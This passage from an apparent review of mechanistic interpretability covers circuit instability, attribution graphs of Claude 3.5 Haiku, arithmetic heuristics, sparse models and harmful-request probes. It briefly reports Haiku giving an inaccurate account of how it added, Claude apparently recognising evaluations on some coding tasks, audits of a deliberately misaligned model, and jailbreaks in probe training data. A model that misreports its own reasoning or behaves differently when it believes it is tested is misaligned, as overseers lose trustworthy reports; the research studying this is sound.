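| Components | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, removing a task's component circuit greatly reduced performance on that task, but removing another task's circuit reduced it almost as much. Someone who tested only for necessity would have concluded that the circuit explained the task. The RelP component circuits are weaker evidence about specificity because removing them barely affected their own tasks, so the effect couldn't be much larger than that of removing another task's circuit.

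The low specificity is partly due to the size of the components. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10 percent is only 24 components, and nearly all of those in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. The model has 26 MLP blocks, so these circuits contain most of them whatever the task, and the circuits for logic and IOI were identical. Removing almost all of a model's MLP blocks would harm nearly any task, so the harm is little evidence about how the model handles logic or names in particular. But the Llama circuits contained about 70 components, more than half of them attention heads, and their specificity gaps were still close to zero (−0.6 and 0.2 points). The low specificity is therefore not just a result of Gemma having so few components.

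Subtracting the shared parts did not isolate a mechanism for each task either. Li and Subramani took pairs of component circuits and separately ablated the parts found in both and the parts found in only one. Removing the shared parts caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the parts found only in one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since removing the parts exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by only 25 percent on the other tasks.

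The neuron circuits have the opposite weakness, because very little of what the model uses on one addition problem belongs to a common addition circuit. Their reuse of 3.9 percent is still far more than chance would give. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neurons would appear in half of the circuits. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI also left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so it failed the basic test. That may be partly because these circuits contain only MLP neurons, while the published IOI circuit consists of attention heads.

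The main results held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. The choice between EAP-IG and RelP made more difference. Even in the Llama models, where the two methods' scores agreed best, their component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. The tasks all have short answers and the models are small, so the pattern may differ in larger models or on problems that take many steps. Reuse can also change during training. In OLMo-2-1B, the share of components that recurred in at least 95 percent of examples was 44 to 67 percent in the first 32 billion tokens, and at most 26 percent later in the main training stage.

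### Learned features and shared machinery

SAE features are narrower than components and may correspond to concepts that recur across examples, so they might form more specific circuits. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using a published SAE for the residual stream after each layer. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with gaps of 28.3 and 29.7 percent of baseline accuracy, but they were about ten times smaller, which makes them easier to read.

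Circuits of SAE features were not much more consistent than circuits of neurons, except on addition, where reuse rose from 4 percent with neurons to 41 percent with features. Feature reuse was 22 percent for IOI, 29 percent for the colour questions, and 2 to 5 percent for logic and the two sets of science questions. For component circuits, reuse was at least 91 percent on every task. SAEs with four times as many features did not improve reuse on the three tasks the researchers checked. The test also did not cover the whole model, because the researchers left each SAE's reconstruction error unchanged when they removed features. At one layer, that error accounted for 53 percent of the variance.

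The IOI result shows how a circuit for a task can fail to explain an answer. Ablating the 256 features that many IOI examples shared left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating the features chosen separately for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. The task's circuit therefore leaves out the features that explain why the model chose "Mary".

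Low specificity may also come from the models themselves rather than a failure of the method. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, which could help models generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Another attended to the tokens each task depended on, giving 34 percent of its attention to the digits in addition problems, for example, and 47 percent to the names in IOI.

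This view is reasonable, and a head that finds the relevant words in any prompt would be worth understanding. But if it is right, shared parts are weaker evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Earlier researchers found that the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 percent of their attention heads, and interpreted this as a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions, so shared parts may only show that both tasks involve reading text. To claim a shared algorithm, researchers would need to show that the overlap is greater than for unrelated tasks, or that the shared parts do the same thing in both.

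### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

Circuits can also differ because researchers estimate them from a limited number of examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that patching measures a connection's effect exactly on a single pair of prompts, but a circuit for a task depends on the average effect over all prompts for that task. Researchers can only estimate this average from a sample, and they then use a cutoff to decide which connections to keep.

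Because a connection enters the circuit only if its average effect is above a cutoff, a small change in that average can add or remove the connection. Suppose the cutoff is 0.25 and a connection has effects of 0.9, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.1 on four prompts. Its average effect is 0.3, so it enters the circuit. Without the prompt that gave 0.9, the average would be 0.1 and the connection would drop out.

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI and found that many effects varied greatly between prompts. A fast approximation was even noisier relative to the average effect. They then repeated circuit discovery on 100 datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed, and also varied the wording, the way of corrupting the input and the method's settings. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the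 circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. No method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes, much as other scientists report error bars. This would help with variation that comes from sampling, but not with variation that arises because the model uses different parts for different prompts. In that case, more data would make the average more precise without making it a better description of any single prompt.

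Wu and colleagues reduced the sampling problem with a better estimate, called CEAP. EAP-IG averages the output's slope over several steps between two prompts, giving each step equal weight. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where it has no effect, and by 3 in the second half, where each unit adds 2 to the output. The true effect is 6, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average slope of 1 and gets 4. CEAP multiplies each rise by the slope at that step and gets 6. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts at a time, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were no less faithful.

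### A new phrasing, a new circuit

Better estimates did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several templates, and extracted a circuit for each. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks, IOI and completing a date range with a later year.

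*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that averaging over many phrasings does not reveal the model's circuit for a task, because there may be no such circuit. People can phrase a task in more ways than anyone can test, so an engineer who modifies a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't be sure what will happen with a phrasing they haven't tested. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract calls it "impossible" to find a comprehensive circuit, but the full text says only that it "may be challenging". Training models so that most of their weights are zero tends to make circuits more compact, but it did not clearly help.

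The stronger wording goes beyond the evidence, because the two groups in GPT-2 small suggest that many phrasings may share one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for single IOI prompts also cluster into families. If a few families covered most ordinary phrasings, researchers could describe each family and check which one a new prompt belonged to. They would still need to know whether the number of families stops growing as they add more varied prompts.

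Alternatively, circuits with different connections may carry out the same steps. Franco and colleagues found that a name mover head can keep its role across templates even when the signals it carries differ. Comparing lists of connections can't show whether two circuits carry out the same steps, so researchers have to test whether one can work in place of the other.

### One computation or several

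*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran such a test on a simple copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a fifth, mixed condition. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

The circuits looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was only 0.37 between two circuits from different bands, and 0.39 even between two from the same band. Someone who extracted one circuit from rare words and one from common words could easily have concluded that the model copies them in different ways.

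To check this, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. The added connections helped other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as their own, depending on the model. If they were specialised for rare words, they should have helped little with common ones. In models larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also suggested that the representations were interchangeable. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

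To check that their circuit tests could detect a difference in mechanism, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the circuit tests then detected the difference. The evidence for a single copying mechanism is therefore fairly strong, though the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

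Chen and colleagues looked for differences instead. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do IOI with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Other common benchmark tasks gave overlaps of 5 to 11 percent. Across 20 searches for IOI, the circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

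They conclude that a task has many valid circuits and no privileged one, and that these are alternative mechanisms active in ordinary use, not backups that start working only after damage. They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that such alternatives must exist, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that different sets of connections will add up to nearly the same output.

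The paper's results suggest that the circuits may still share a common core. The 11 shared connections were over 90 percent accurate on their own, so the low overlap comes mostly from the roughly 900 other connections in each circuit, many of which may contribute little. The model without the first circuit still contains about 93 percent of the second, but it was only 46 percent accurate, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Either the shared connections are essential, or the connections outside the second circuit interfere.

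Chen and colleagues answer that even the core is replaceable. They reduced it to a chain of three connections, from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head and on to the output. This chain alone was 86.7 percent accurate. Without these connections, they could not find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they could find one for each of its two sentence templates separately. Removing any one connection from the full model made almost no difference, while removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 percent. It is puzzling that accuracy fell only after two were removed, because removing one should already break the chain.

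The three-connection circuit may not reflect how the full model does the task. Its attention head, head 7 in layer 10, is a known copy suppression head, a type that works against the correct answer in GPT-2 small. With most of its inputs set to zero, the head has no information to determine where it attends, so it presumably attends to every word equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this explanation is right, the search found a way for the head to solve the task when the rest of the model is removed, rather than what the head normally does.

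Circuits also overlap more when the test is more demanding. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits with an overlap as low as 0.064 when a circuit only had to choose the right name. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap was 0.340. They take the higher overlap to mean that these circuits preserve more than the task requires. The overlap may also be lower under the looser test because circuits can pass it by reaching the right name in ways the model does not.

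The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Both show that no single list of connections is the circuit for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives good evidence that different lists can describe one computation, at least for copying. Chen and colleagues show that their circuits use different connections in different layers, but showing that these are different mechanisms also requires evidence that the circuits go through different intermediate steps. Researchers could test whether each circuit detects the repeated name before it copies the other one.

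Coarser descriptions may be more stable than lists of connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines transformers that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The circuits' exact connections overlapped little, sometimes no more than random, while the set of selected attention heads stayed stable. The paper recommends that researchers state which circuit they report, which cutoff produced it and at what level they compare it with others.

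### Keeping only the stable parts

Researchers can also build stability into the search. *Certified Circuits* runs an existing discovery method on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the parts that it selects consistently. For example, it might keep a connection that appears in 97 of 100 runs but discard one that appears in 55. It guarantees mathematically that the decisions about the remaining parts won't change after a limited number of edits to the dataset. In tests on two types of image model and GPT-2, the resulting circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate and had up to 80 percent fewer parts than those from the original methods. They also held up better on images unlike those used to find them.

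This works well against chance variation in the sampled examples. A simpler version also helped in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where keeping the connections found in most of the repeated extractions raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But the guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, and rewriting every prompt in a new template would probably exceed that number. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the original method measures the right thing, because a method with a consistent bias would produce a stable but misleading circuit.

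Certification could favour parts that explain little. The MLP blocks that appear in nearly every Gemma circuit would easily pass a stability test, while the features that select "Mary" in one sentence and "Alice" in another would probably fail it. Researchers would still have to ablate a certified circuit on other tasks to find out whether it is specific to the original one.

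## Case studies: tracing the computation behind one answer

A circuit for a task averages over many prompts, so it can leave out the parts that determine one answer, such as the features that selected "Mary" in the IOI experiments. The alternative is to trace the answer to a single prompt back through the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for doing this, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

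### Building an attribution graph

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks. They use a transcoder rather than an SAE because an SAE describes activations but not the steps between them. A transcoder is a network that takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output using many sparse features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help rebuild the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

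Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains a researcher must follow. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, one graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced that path with features in the first layer. They acknowledge that this shortening can also hide steps the model actually takes.

A replacement model uses the features in place of the MLP blocks. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50 percent of test prompts. To keep very easy tokens from inflating this figure, the researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features but a larger reconstruction error (21.7 percent, compared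 with 11.5 percent), so there is no reason to assume that it agrees more often.

A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to what the features failed to reconstruct. They also copy the original model's attention weights and normalisation factors for that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

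Fixing attention and normalisation also makes the features' effects on one another additive. A feature with strength a contributes a × w to a later feature's input, where w is the weight of the connection between them. In a hypothetical example using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "Texas" feature with strength 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and error terms contribute 1, so the total input is 6, and the sixth that comes from error terms is unexplained.

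The researchers work backwards from the answer, computing what contributed to its score, then what contributed to those contributors, until they reach the words of the prompt. To measure a feature's influence on the answer, they express each input to a node as a share of that node's total input, multiply the shares along each path from the feature to the answer, and add the results. In the example, "Texas" supplies a third of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the answer, "Texas" has an influence of one-sixth along this path.

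Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence, then the connections that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically keeps one in 10 nodes and one in 500 connections, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The table shows how the threshold affected the graph for one short prompt, in which the model had to finish the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for.

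| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

In the last step, the researchers group similar features by hand. In the graph for a similar acronym, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough. The final diagrams also leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply to the larger graphs behind them.

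### How well the graphs hold up

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contains a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento".

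The researchers chose their labels and groups before running such tests, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But the tests are coarse, because the researchers often had to push features to negative values, rather than just switch them off, to change an answer, and they typically picked the range of layers with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that their method of intervening makes the direct effect of one feature on another almost bound to match the graph. Stronger evidence comes from checking that the effects further along, and the final answer, change as expected.

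In a broader check on 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

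Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is informal and comes from the method's developers, but it is a good reason not to judge the method by its published examples.

Many of the failures come from attention. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model uses induction heads to predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to it. Older methods had already revealed why, so the graph explains less here than they did. Similarly, Haiku correctly chose option B when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945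 as correct.

Error terms can also hide the answer's origin. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal. An ordinary graph shows only active features, so it would not show that features for familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question.

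We may also learn little about one prompt from the graph for another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, which they attribute to feature splitting. Two graphs can therefore differ more than the computations they represent.

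### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest case study, because researchers can check each feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. For ordinary text, they would have to guess a feature's meaning from examples. They report that such guessing had misled them even with addition, when they thought a feature for "6 plus 9" represented any sum ending in 5.

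In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, and from there to one for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within 5 of 92. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

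The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the network needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one term that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, u(a) + v(b). Imagine a feature meant to detect every sum equal to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to

u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3),

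which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two sums both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A network can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations and then collecting those with the same answer.

The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the sign of the features in each. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, as would be expected if it had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths, but adding the remaining digit to itself does not explain every answer.

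When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. This account was wrong, because the graph contains no such procedure. A model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and this is separate from how it learns to add.

The feature for "6 plus 9" also affects predictions far outside arithmetic prompts. It is active in academic citations where a journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its founding ends in 9, so their sum, the expected publication year, ends in 5. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998. Explaining one sum therefore helped explain a prediction in a very different text, which happened in few of the case studies.

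### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they studied Llama3-8B on the four basic arithmetic operations and reported similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models combine many narrow rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than following a general algorithm or memorising each answer.

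One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 30 other numbers. Other neurons can narrow the choice. If a second neuron favoured answers from 140 to 160 and a third favoured answers ending in 8, only 158 would get a higher score from all three. Removing the second would leave 158 tied with 168 and 178, so the model might still answer correctly.

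To find such neurons, Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to identify the heads and MLP blocks that matter for arithmetic. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent), or 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers then compared each neuron's activity with rules they had defined, and 91 percent of the neurons fitted at least one.

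The circuit of heads and MLP blocks had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness here compares the correct answer's score with the highest score, so it can be high even when a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the correct one. The circuit therefore did not necessarily give the right answer 96 percent of the time.

The ablation experiments are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. It fell less on other problems. The researchers also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would need for it. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training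 they checked.

Ameisen and colleagues confirm much of this picture in Haiku, but they also find that the rules are ordered. Rules about the inputs feed table entries, which feed rules about the answer, so they suggest calling the system a graph of heuristics rather than a bag. The two studies used different models and different units, and it is unclear which difference accounts for the extra structure. Both can be loosely described as finding rules about size and rules about remainders that work in parallel. That description has held in models from several developers, although there is no reason to expect their neurons to match.

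### When a list of causes explains an answer

In principle, we can always list every cause of a token's score, because the score is a sum of contributions from the network's parts. This is true even of a network with random weights. A list of 3,200 neurons therefore doesn't count as an explanation just because their contributions add up to the right total.

One reasonable requirement for a shorter description is that researchers can use it to work out what is on the list. The bag of heuristics meets this requirement fairly well, because Nikankin and colleagues could use the numbers in a problem to identify the important neurons. There are also only a few kinds of rules, although many neurons carry them out.

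The description should also explain why the model gave this answer and not another. For 36 + 59, the last-digit path rules out 94 and the size path rules out 85. Adding every feature for "this is a sum" would make the description more complete, but those features support 94 and 85 as much as 95, so they don't help explain why the model answered 95.

Predicting the model's mistakes is harder. The problems it got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that it might fail where too few rules applied. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was a little lower on the failures. This explains in general terms why the model errs, but it isn't enough to predict which problems it will get wrong.

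Lindsey and colleagues suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. If so, every readable explanation leaves out real causes, and its usefulness depends on the question being asked. Leaving out hundreds of small causes does little harm if they affect the answers 95 and 85 equally, but it matters a great deal if some of them would change the answer on the next prompt. A graph for a single prompt can't show which is true.

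### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid the replacement model, which may be part of the problem, and use gradients to estimate how much each of the model's own MLP neurons affects an output. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. They also studied the Dallas problem and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

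This approach needs no extra training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take nearly 4,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The neurons are also the model's own parts, so no cause can be hidden by reconstruction error. However, a list of MLP neurons does not explain what determines where attention heads attend, so the "Aunt Sally" problem remains. Successful steering also does not show that the circuit is complete, since a small group of neurons can redirect an answer that many others normally support.

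The two groups tested neurons differently, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Ameisen and colleagues set all weak neuron activations to zero on general text, and found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on their measures of interpretability and sparsity. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind particular behaviours. Those neurons may also change from example to example, as Li and Subramani found.

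### Training a model with few connections

A more drastic approach is to train a model that is easier to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

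The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

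One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron activates on both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is either a neuron or a channel that reads from or writes to the stream. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could inspect all of them, not only the nine that this task uses.

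Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists and found that the full model did fail this way.

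The bag of heuristics could not provide this kind of prediction. The same long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is encouraging for using sparse models to learn about dense ones, but the dense models could fail for other reasons, so the shared failure does not show that they use the same circuit.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed made it worse at predicting text. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The circuits they explained in detail are also favourable cases. They chose three tasks that looked simple, spent about a day on each and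 removed some unnecessary parts by hand. Some nodes in these circuits had other meanings on other text.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it tested. It also reports that a large fraction of all weights can be explained if zeros are included. That wider count is not very informative, because a model with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights would score at least 99.9 percent even if nobody understood its nonzero weights.

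To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention layer and MLP block. They also train mixed runs, part sparse and part dense, to produce output close to the dense model's. They call the results preliminary. A sparse model connected in this way is another replacement model, so researchers would have to check, as with attribution graphs, that changing an intermediate step has similar effects in both models.

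### Putting an activation into words

Reading circuits and graphs still requires an expert. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the outputs of earlier tools as complex objects. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) aim for descriptions in plain English. They jointly train one model to turn an activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The text scores higher when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original.

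The method can express ideas that a researcher would have to piece together from a list of features. For example, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the work, reports that the decoded activations indicated that Claude had registered the task as an evaluation on 26 percent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified.

A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the text is true. For example, the writing model might use "ancient" for every activation about Rome and "modern" for every one about Milan. The rebuilding model could learn to use these words to distinguish the two, even if the activations held no information about age. The blog post warns that the explanations can contain false claims and depend on the layer, and recommends checking recurring themes by other means before treating them as findings.

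Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* also reports a test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that used the autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is better evidence than a reconstruction score because the researchers knew the right answer. But the tests of activation oracles suggested that success with planted behaviour may not carry over to ordinary models.

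The Jacobian lens gives a more limited reading, a set of single words. It leaves less room for invention because it relies on the model's own outputs, but single words can't express how the ideas relate. For example, "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" would not show whether the model was still computing the capital of Texas or had already computed it.

Neither kind of reading shows what caused the answer. An accurate description of the activation halfway through 36 + 59 might include a sum near 92 and a final digit of 5, but it would not identify the features that produced those two facts or show that later layers combine them. To establish that the answer depended on these facts, a researcher would still have to change the part of the activation that represents them and run the model again.

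## Practical use: what the evidence means for interpretability as a research strategy

Even an incomplete explanation of a model could be useful if it helps with a practical task, such as recognising dangerous requests or uncovering a hidden flaw. Since 2025, researchers have compared interpretability tools with simpler methods on measurable tasks like these. The simpler methods have usually done better, and this has changed what some leading researchers think the field should aim for.

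### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model. Using activations from Gemma 2 9B, they compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the residual stream, with an SAE probe, which uses only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar requests because, with only a few meaningful features, it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

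They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful ones came with a jailbreak, a passage meant to make the model ignore its safeguards. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for its word count. The test set had 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

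The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This loss doesn't explain the whole gap, and Smith and colleagues consider several other causes. For example, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly.

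The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training request seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared SAE probes with other methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that simple methods could also expose such flaws, and that adding SAEs did not consistently improve detection. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe these results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones.

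Google DeepMind's team then cut back its fundamental research on SAEs but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should find, so a test on harmful requests, which can be labelled in advance, favours the probe. An SAE might be more useful for finding something that nobody thought to label.

### Steering a model towards a concept

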